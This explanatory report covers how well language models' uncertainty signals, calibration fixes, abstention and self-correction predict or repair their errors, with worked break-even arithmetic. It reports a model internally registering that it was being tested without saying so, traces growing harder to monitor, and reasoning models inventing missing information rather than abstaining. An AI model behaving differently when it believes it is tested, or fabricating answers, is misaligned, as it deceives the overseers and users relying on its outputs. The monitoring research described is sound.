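Chen and colleagues call such errors "stable-but-wrong", and in one test these errors reversed the signal. On 300 ReClor logic questions, the AUROC of the instability score for Llama 3.2 1B was 0.05, meaning that right answers were nearly always less stable than wrong ones. Only eight answers were right, partly because of the strict answer format, so the exact figure is unreliable. But a controller tuned on maths problems would have interrupted most of those eight and let many errors through.

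A signal can have a respectable AUROC and still miss many of these errors. Suppose it cannot distinguish a share $s$ of the errors from right answers, but separates all the others perfectly. Its AUROC is then $1 - s/2$. At an AUROC of 0.75, about what semantic entropy achieved in Wang and colleagues' tests, up to half of the errors could be indistinguishable from right answers, and no threshold would separate them.

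Probes have a better chance of catching confident errors, because their training examples can include them. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which models encoded the right answer in their hidden states while consistently writing a wrong one. A probe might catch such errors. If the model doesn't encode the right answer anywhere, catching the error will probably require outside information.

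### Do the signals carry over to new tasks and models?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether newline probes transfer between tasks by training them on either MNLI or TriviaQA and applying them to the other. A probe trained on MNLI predicted Gemma's verdicts on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.93, not far below the 0.99 of a probe trained on TriviaQA. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored only 0.59 on MNLI, compared with 0.87 for one trained on MNLI. For predicting which revisions would succeed, transfer was close to chance in both directions (0.48 and 0.55). A plausible reason is that whether a model can repair an answer depends on what it knows about the subject.

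van Dijk's probes relied on different attention heads for different datasets. No head appeared in all four, and no head at a given position was useful in all three models. The mismatch between models is unsurprising, because separately trained models have no reason to give the same position the same job. The mismatch between datasets is harder to interpret. Leaving out the 50 most influential heads did not hurt the probe on TriviaQA, so many heads seem to carry much the same information, and two probes could pick different heads while reading a similar signal. Training on one dataset and testing on another would settle it, and van Dijk leaves that for future work.

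Formulas such as semantic entropy and the instability score need no labelled errors and work on different models without retraining, but they are only moderately accurate. Trained probes can score above 0.9 on the task they were trained on, but each new model requires new labels and a new choice of layer. The evidence that a frozen model's signals predict its errors is strong for new questions of a familiar kind. For new kinds of task, the evidence is thin and mixed, and it comes entirely from open models of 27 billion parameters or fewer.

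### Translating hidden states into text

Developers can read the hidden states of much larger models, and have a growing reason to. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely towards safety tools that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reasoning traces may be becoming a poorer guide to what models compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A controller that looks for doubt in the written steps would face the same difficulty.

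Anthropic's alternative is to translate hidden states into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One turns a hidden state into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information from the hidden state. It doesn't directly reward readable or faithful descriptions, although the descriptions did become more informative during training. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested without this appearing in its output.

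Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled errors and isn't limited to a property chosen in advance. A description might show that a model has treated the car-wash question as one about moving a person, but a person or another model would still have to notice that the question is about moving the car. Lindsey thinks the worry about written traces makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read hidden states directly. The team mainly wants to catch misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and an ordinary calculation error may not show up in the same way.

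## Can a model's confidence be calibrated without changing the model?

A model's confidence can often be calibrated without changing its weights, by using a set of answers marked right or wrong to fit one or two numbers that adjust the confidence to match the model's accuracy. This correction doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones, though, and it may stop working when the questions change.

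### Reading confidence from a finished answer

A controller can estimate a model's confidence by looking up the probability of the answer's tokens, asking the model for a percentage, or drawing several samples and counting how many agree.

Token probabilities are hard to interpret after a reasoning trace. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, C is almost certain to be the next token, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with the percentages models stated as their confidence. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, both measures were about equally well calibrated, though the stated percentages were often slightly better.

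Stated percentages are coarse, however. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports, and reasoning models did so in 61%. Agreement between samples can be even coarser, because five samples allow only five values. A controller therefore has no way to choose between two answers that both have a stated confidence of 95%.

### Fitting a correction

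Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the neural networks of the time were mostly overconfident and that a single fitted number could largely correct them. Their method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities. When the only outcomes are right and wrong, it turns a confidence $c$ into

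$$c' = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A $T$ of 1 leaves every confidence unchanged, a $T$ above 1 pulls it towards 50%, and a $T$ below 1 pushes it away from 50%. The best $T$ is the one that makes the recorded right and wrong answers most probable. Choosing $T$ this way cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. The method shares its name with sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more or less random, but here $T$ changes the reported confidence without changing the answer.

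Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and replaces the confidence $c$ with $\sigma\left(a\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+b\right)$. The offset $b$ matters when a model's confidence is 60% but it is right 10% of the time, because temperature scaling cannot move a score across 50%. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can follow almost any rising curve, but it easily overfits when there are few labelled answers. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), Platt scaling and isotonic regression performed about equally well, while temperature scaling was mostly ineffective.

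### Why rescaling does not find the errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 95% confidence every time, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the calibration error is $|0.70-0.95| = 0.25$. A temperature of about 3.5 turns each 95% into 70% and reduces the error to zero. The Brier score also improves, from 0.27 to 0.21.

But the controller still receives the same confidence score for every answer, so the AUROC stays at 0.5 after the correction. If the controller can check only 20 answers, it has to choose them at random, and it will find 6 of the 30 errors on average.

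Confidence that varies from answer to answer has the same limitation, because a strictly increasing adjustment preserves the order of the scores and any ties. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression can give different scores the same value, which may shift the AUROC a little in either direction, but it never separates answers that started with the same score. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), Gemma-31B answered yes-or-no questions about whether one variable directly causes another, and raising the temperature lowered its calibration error on several datasets but left its AUROC almost unchanged.

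A better ranking requires more information. Suppose that 50 of the 100 answers were about arithmetic, with 45 right, and 50 were about law, with 25 right. Relabelling the arithmetic answers 90% and the legal ones 50% keeps the calibration error at zero but raises the AUROC to 0.74. A controller that uses its 20 checks on legal answers finds 10 errors instead of 6. Relabelling by subject is not a rescaling, because it can give different labels to answers with the same stated confidence.

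More elaborate processing doesn't always add information. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked 200 cases by how likely each was to end in a finding of violation. Its AUROC was 0.85 before a pipeline meant to combine evidence about uncertainty processed its output, and 0.78 afterward. With so few cases the drop could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

### How well calibrated are current models?

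Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. On average, the models were 88% confident but right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which someone of a given age and sex would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. The true probabilities came from US life tables. On average, the models stated a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 10%, and an 81% chance of being within twenty years, when it was 92%. Their confidence rose with the true probability but by too little, as one would expect if confidence is a noisy reading of accuracy. The five reasoning models had an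 average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the six chat models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave fifteen newer models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

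The Brier score partly reflects accuracy, so it helps to compare it with the score from stating the same confidence on every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% on every question would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, which is better, so its confidence carried information about individual answers. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% on every question would have scored 0.208, but the volunteer scored 0.105. By this comparison the volunteer's confidence was more informative than Gemini's, perhaps because someone who has just looked up an answer knows whether they found it.

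Models still have large calibration errors on hard questions. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports a version of calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. When the test came out in 2025, models typically had errors above 80 percentage points. In late 2026, errors among the twelve most accurate entries ranged from 20 to 57 points. The most accurate entry answered 55% of questions correctly and had an error of 39 points. The organisers chose questions that leading models at the time got wrong, which selects for confident mistakes.

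The most extreme recent case of overconfidence is in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). The study had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast before attempting them was 62%. It settled nine, or 10%, each with a computer-checked proof. Picking problems by the model's own estimates favours those it overestimates, so the design would produce some overconfidence, but hardly a gap this large.

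The forecasts were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely. Temperature scaling could not have corrected the forecasts, because they were all at least 50% and it cannot move such forecasts below 50%. Platt scaling could have corrected them, and even a constant forecast of 10% would have lowered the Brier score from 0.35 to 0.09.

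### Declining to answer

Some questions have no right answer to be confident about. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention its weight. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that the models should not have answered outright. They made some of these questions by deleting the background information from maths and science problems. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version.

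Training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% in a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and a 32-billion-parameter model called s1.1, compared with similar models without that training. They often made up the missing information instead, sometimes after their reasoning traces had expressed uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't reflect this. An added control process might be able to use that internal signal.

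These results are from 2025, and newer models vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a 50% confidence target. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads with a net score of 67, having answered 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% wrongly, so when it did not know the answer, it guessed wrongly more often than it declined.

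Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they failed to answer correctly, but their net scores were no higher than 64, so they got at most about two thirds of all the questions right. For the very small LFM3-1.7B the figure was 8%, perhaps because it declined nearly everything. Anthropic reports the same tradeoff between two of its models. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

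### Selective answering

A controller outside the model can impose abstention by setting a confidence threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines selective prediction as answering when confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and abstaining otherwise. If the confidence is perfectly calibrated, the expected error rate among the answered questions is at most $1-\tau$, so a threshold of 80% keeps it to 20% or less.

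This guarantee can be useless for deciding which questions a model should answer. After the relabelling from 95% to 70%, the model declines all 100 questions if the threshold is 80%, and answers all of them with 30 errors if it is 60%. A badly calibrated model that gave every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one would be far more useful. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective answering.

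Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimated how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining when its confidence scores are realistic. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. In published tests on factual questions, they found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the loss was about 28%. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. They suggest that models give doubtful answers and say how doubtful they are. This keeps the correct answers that a threshold would discard, but it does not remove confident errors.

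### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated.

Suppose we have 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each one, we compute $s_i = 1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the right option. We sort these scores and let $\hat q$ be the 90th smallest. For a new question, we keep every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 0.92, we keep every option with a probability of at least 8%.

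The method works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore falls within the first 90 places at least 90% of the time. In general, with $n$ labelled questions and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, and the set $C(x)$ for a new question $x$ with right answer $y$ satisfies

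$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee assumes only that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. It also holds for a model with poor discrimination, but that model's sets will be larger.

If a controller accepts an answer when the set has only one member and runs a check otherwise, the 90% guarantee does not cover the answers it accepts. Suppose that 60 of 100 questions get sets of several options, and each of these sets includes the right answer. The other 40 questions get a single option, which is right 30 times. The sets contain the right answer for 90 of the 100 questions, which meets the guarantee, but a quarter of the answers that the controller accepts are wrong.

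### When the questions change

All of these methods assume that new questions resemble the labelled ones. The temperature of 3.5 fitted the model that was always 95% confident, but it would make the average confidences in the life-expectancy test less accurate. It would move 34% to 45%, when the truth was 10%, and 81% to 60%, when the truth was 92%. Both changes are toward 50%, and the confidences in this test should move away from it.

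Conformal prediction fails in a similar way. If the 99 labelled questions were trivia and the new ones are about law, the model may give the right answers lower probabilities than it did for the trivia. More of them will then fall below the cut-off, and the sets will miss the right answer more than 10% of the time.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving more weight to labelled questions whose wording resembles the new one. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, this kept coverage closer to the target than the standard method did. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with a changing mix of question types, but its guarantee depends on a classifier that reliably recognises the types. Neither approach can help much with questions unlike any in the labelled set.

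The guarantee can also fail when the question stays the same and only the context around it changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models were shown wrong answers that all the other models in a group agreed on. Coverage fell most on low-confidence questions, where a controller most needs the guarantee. It dropped from 87% to 47% there, while the average an operator would monitor was still 76%.

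Calibration also depends on the model's settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight models under twelve configurations. They found that coverage could fall well short of what standard tests suggest if someone changed the temperature after calibration or stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. The Epistemic Control Loop would itself change the temperature whenever it responded to stress by making sampling less random. If its confidence scores came from the altered probabilities, it would need a separate calibration for each setting it uses.

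## Can a model correct its own reasoning without outside help?

A model can sometimes correct its own reasoning, mainly when an answer is easier to check than to find. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside information about whether that answer was right. Revision usually fixes some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong, so its effect on accuracy depends on both how well the model revises and how often its first answers were right.

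### The break-even rule

Suppose a model with accuracy $a$ revises every answer once. Let $r$ be the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and $h$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Wrong answers make up a share $1-a$ of the total, so accuracy changes by

$$r(1-a) - ha.$$

This is the earlier condition for a controller, simplified to the case where the controller flags everything. With $r = 0.20$ and $h = 0.05$, revision raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model starts at 60% (8 gained, 3 lost). It makes no net difference at 80% and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points at 90%. Both rates are the same in all three cases, but the higher the starting accuracy, the fewer errors there are to fix and the more right answers revision can spoil.

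The gain is zero when $a = r/(r+h)$, which is 80% in this example. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the requirement for a gain rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the chance of fixing a wrong answer must be more than 3 times the chance of spoiling a right one, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times. A model that is right 95% of the time will therefore lose accuracy if it spoils more than one right answer in 19, even if it fixes every error.

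If the model keeps revising and both chances stay the same, its accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$a_t = a^* + (1-r-h)^t\,(a_0 - a^*), \qquad a^* = \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

In the example, each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% and then 68.75%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then 85.6%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a formula of this form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and report that it closely predicted the accuracy of a range of models from a single round of revision.

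Accuracy can level off while individual answers keep changing. At 80% accuracy, each further round corrects 4% of the answers and turns another 4% from right to wrong. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed models switching back and forth between answers in this way.

The two chances probably change, because the easy errors get fixed first. Reitich tested a related assumption by chaining two different revision steps on arithmetic and algebra problems. Combining the separately measured rates predicted the overall effect well on average, but the predictions were off by as much as 13 percentage points.

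### Early experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known negative result is from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked several models to review their own answers and then answer again. After two rounds, accuracy was lower for every model on every question set. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%. Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. If Llama's rates were constant, each round corrected about 20% of its wrong answers and made about 42% of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy would have settled near 32% after further rounds.

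GPT-4's score dropped only slightly, from 191 right answers out of 200 before the first round to 183 after it. Reitich works out from these totals that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, since it could have fixed at most nine errors.

Some earlier studies had reported large gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This sets $h$ to zero, because the model never revises a right answer. Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the correct answers as a stopping signal, but fell to 38.1% after one round without them. The stopping signal could account for nearly all of the gain, since replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options, up to twice, would have raised accuracy to about 88%.

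Other gains came from a poor first prompt. With the prompts of an earlier study, revision raised the score on a constrained-writing task from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. They also compared debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%.

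Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the wording of the review prompt had caused much of the damage. In one of their examples, a model answers that a snake in tall grass is most likely in a field, then switches to a tropical forest when prompted to find problems with its answer. With neutral wording and no random sampling, the accuracy of the same version of GPT-3.5 that Huang and colleagues had used rose from 75.9% to between 76.0% and 76.5% on CommonsenseQA. This is good evidence that the drop to 38% was not inevitable. But the largest gain is about seven questions out of 1,221, which is weak evidence that models have an intrinsic ability to correct themselves.

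### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To correct its reasoning deliberately, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) tested the last two abilities separately in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*. If the result in the title holds generally, a controller that could locate errors would be useful even if the model couldn't locate them itself.

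In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured all three on harder GSM8K problems with three older models. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10%. Yet when Li asked them to check and correct their work, GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29%. A model can evidently repair an error without noticing it, just by solving the problem again. The detection rates are hard to interpret, though, because Li showed the models only their wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

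Hints about the error's location made GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku worse, cutting their repairs to 15% and 13%. This doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, because the hints came from the models themselves and may have pointed to the wrong step. (Li's abstract states that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.)

DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate of the three models, at 94%, but repaired the smallest share of its errors, 17%. Li argues that stronger models make fewer arithmetic slips, so their remaining errors are mostly misunderstandings, which are harder to fix. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, which gives a 95% interval of 6% to 35%, so the models' repair rates may not really differ. If Li is right, however, the repair rate $r$ falls as accuracy $a$ rises, and good models reach the break-even point sooner than a fixed $r$ would suggest.

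Newer models often detect a problem and then fail to repair it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that when models including GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed an answer during self-correction, the new answer was wrong 65% to 89% of the time. A wrong new answer lowers accuracy only if the original was right, and the paper reports that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer. That figure is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's debate experiments, in which Llama 3.2 1B fell from 42% to 33%. Even so, a controller should not assume that a changed answer has been corrected.

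### Tasks where revision helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on tasks that differ in how easy an answer is to check. The clearest success was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. These values are hard to find but easy to check by going through the list. On average, revision removed about two thirds of the models' errors. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

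Revision also helped more on the parts of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, that two judge models rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). It helped little or not at all on tasks such as recommending films, where there is not much to check or work out. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell by about a tenth.

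Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as voting over several samples. Some of the gains may therefore come from the extra attempt rather than from checking the first one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested far more models, running 29 open ones in 82 combinations of model and task. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82. It did the most harm on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where 20 of 28 models got worse. Zhang also tried five review prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and pushing the models to change their answers spoiled more answers than it fixed.

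The counts in these two studies make it possible to work out the break-even accuracy, $r/(r+h)$, for particular models:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
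| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 87.8% | +1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91.5% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam multiple choice | 34.2% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 37.0% | +1.2 |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Llama 3.1 70B both fixed a larger share of their errors than Gemini 3 Pro did on BBEH, but they lost accuracy because they started above their break-even points. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro had many errors to fix but also changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones, perhaps because some of the right answers were lucky guesses. The rates at which a model fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones depend on the task as well as the model, so a developer would have to measure them again for each use.

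In Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K, revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 17% to 43%, though the model also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. But Reitich measured 72% for a Llama 3.2 model on the same problems without any revision. The 17% starting score therefore probably reflects a poor prompt or answer format, the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in earlier studies.

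A system can also revise only some of its answers. Zhang trained classifiers to decide, based on the first response, whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on Corr2Cause, which tests reasoning about cause and correlation, revising every answer raised accuracy by 28 points, while selective revision left it unchanged. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that the test questions were always separate from the training questions.

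### Overshoot and oscillation

Control engineers have standard measures of how a feedback loop behaves over time, and *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) defines three such measures for self-correction. After each round, GPT-4 receives an error score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. The score combines disagreement among five samples, the model's stated confidence and its own check of each step.

- The loop converges if the last round changes the score by less than 0.05.
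- It overshoots if the score rises by more than 0.1 in any round, meaning that the answer appears to have got worse.
- It oscillates if the model changes its answer and then changes it back.

The controller uses the same signals. It returns to the previous version after an overshoot, picks the version with the lowest score after an oscillation, and stops after three rounds. On 440 reasoning tasks, GPT-4 got 58.4% right with no correction, 61.2% when simply told to reconsider, and 79.8% with the full controller. Overshoot fell from 22.7% of tasks with the instruction to reconsider to 8.2% with the controller, and oscillation fell from 14.5% to 3.6%.

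Overshoot and convergence depend on the system's estimate of its own errors, not on the true answers, so a loop that settles on a wrong answer still counts as converged. The break-even arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many right answers each method made wrong. The simple prompt fixed 32.4% of the wrong answers, which should have raised accuracy by 13.5 points. Accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, so the prompt must have made right answers wrong on about 10.7% of tasks. The same calculation gives 7.2% for the controller, a reduction of about a third, while measured overshoot fell by nearly two thirds.

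The experiment still provides some support for going back to an earlier version, since accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.1% without this step. But a majority vote over five samples reached 67.5% without the controller, which uses more computing than that vote, so a fair comparison would be with a vote over more samples.

### Stated confidence at the moment of error

A controller that acts during reasoning has to detect when an error has just occurred. The simplest approach is to have the model state its confidence after every step. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). The models made 15,200 attempts at maths problems. After each step, they gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that the whole solution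 was still on track.

Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the errors were ones it could avoid. Given the reference solution, Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each faulty attempt, finding 2,017 in total. On a separate test with known errors, it identified the exact step 85% of the time.

The models' average confidence in the wrong step ranged from 95.3% for Qwen to 99.9% for Phi-4. On-track confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. It also dropped this much at 4.1% of Llama's comparable sound steps, so even such a drop was weak evidence of a mistake.

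Among steps at the same position in a solution, on-track confidence separated wrong from sound reasoning with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561. Theron had to control for position because every step after the first error counts as off track. A rule that rated later steps as less reliable would have scored about 0.7 without using confidence.

The on-track figure also did not reflect how the risk of error accumulates over several steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given the steps before it, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. But the models gave nearly the same number for the whole solution as for the latest step.

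The models may still have had some internal sign of the error. Theron didn't measure token entropy or hidden states, and the newline signal in Gemma 3 shows that a model can contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. But the experiment does rule out the simplest version of step-by-step monitoring for these four models.

### What happens when someone else supplies the doubt

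In the second part of the experiment, Theron cut each solution just after the wrong step, replaced the model's confidence figures and let it continue. Changing both figures from 95% to 10% gave the model no information about what was wrong, but it raised the share of solutions with the right final answer by 3.7 points for Mistral, 6.3 for Qwen, 10.2 for Llama and 22.5 for Phi-4.

Most of the models recovered even more often when they were also instructed to re-examine earlier steps whenever on-track confidence was below 50%. With this instruction and low confidence inserted, Phi-4 recovered in 38.5% of cases, Qwen in 38.0% and Llama in 32.5%, but Mistral in only 9.4%. Telling the models outright that the step contained an error worked about as well. These results partly support Tyen and colleagues, since locating the error for the models helped, but the models still failed to recover in most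 cases.

Inserting doubt after a correct step made Llama less accurate. With the re-examination instruction, Llama went from a correct beginning to the right answer 76.2% of the time when its confidence was shown as 95%, but 53.4% of the time when it was shown as 10%. It backtracked in more than nine out of ten of these solutions that had begun correctly.

An outside monitor that inserts doubt therefore has to be right often enough. Its precision, $\pi$, is the share of its alarms that point to a real error. If doubt gains $G$ points at wrong steps and loses $L$ points at right ones, an average alarm helps only when $\pi G > (1-\pi)L$, or

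$$\pi > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Theron's results give very different requirements for the four models:

| Model | Gain / loss, ordinary prompt | Precision needed | Gain / loss, with instruction to re-examine | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.5 | 36% | 15.0 / 5.8 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 / 13.0 | 56% | 15.9 / 22.8 | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 / 7.6 | 67% | 2.5 / 11.0 | 81% |
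| Phi-4 | 22.5 / 18.1 | 45% | 35.0 / 9.1 | 21% |

The 21% for Phi-4 is the least certain figure, because it rests on 18 sound solutions and the loss was not statistically significant.

A monitor's precision depends on how common errors are as well as on its quality. Suppose one step in 20 contains an error, and a monitor flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of sound ones. In 1,000 steps it raises 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, a precision of 46%. This monitor would help Qwen and harm Llama and Mistral. If only one step in 100 contained an error, its precision would drop to 14%, too low to help any of the four models.

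The requirements in the table are probably a little lenient, because they compare inserted doubt with inserted certainty, while a real controller would leave the model alone when it wasn't inserting doubt. Llama recovered from 13.4% of its errors with its own confidence figures and 10.6% with the forced 95%. If the 13.4% rate were the baseline for errors and the loss at sound steps stayed the same, the precision required for Llama would rise from 56% to about 64%.

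### Do the results carry over to reasoning models?

Theron's models are small and did not go through the reinforcement learning that teaches reasoning models to check and backtrack as they write. The low confidence figures may partly substitute for that training. If so, an extra prompt to reconsider could add less to a reasoning model, which already does much of its reconsidering before it gives a first answer.

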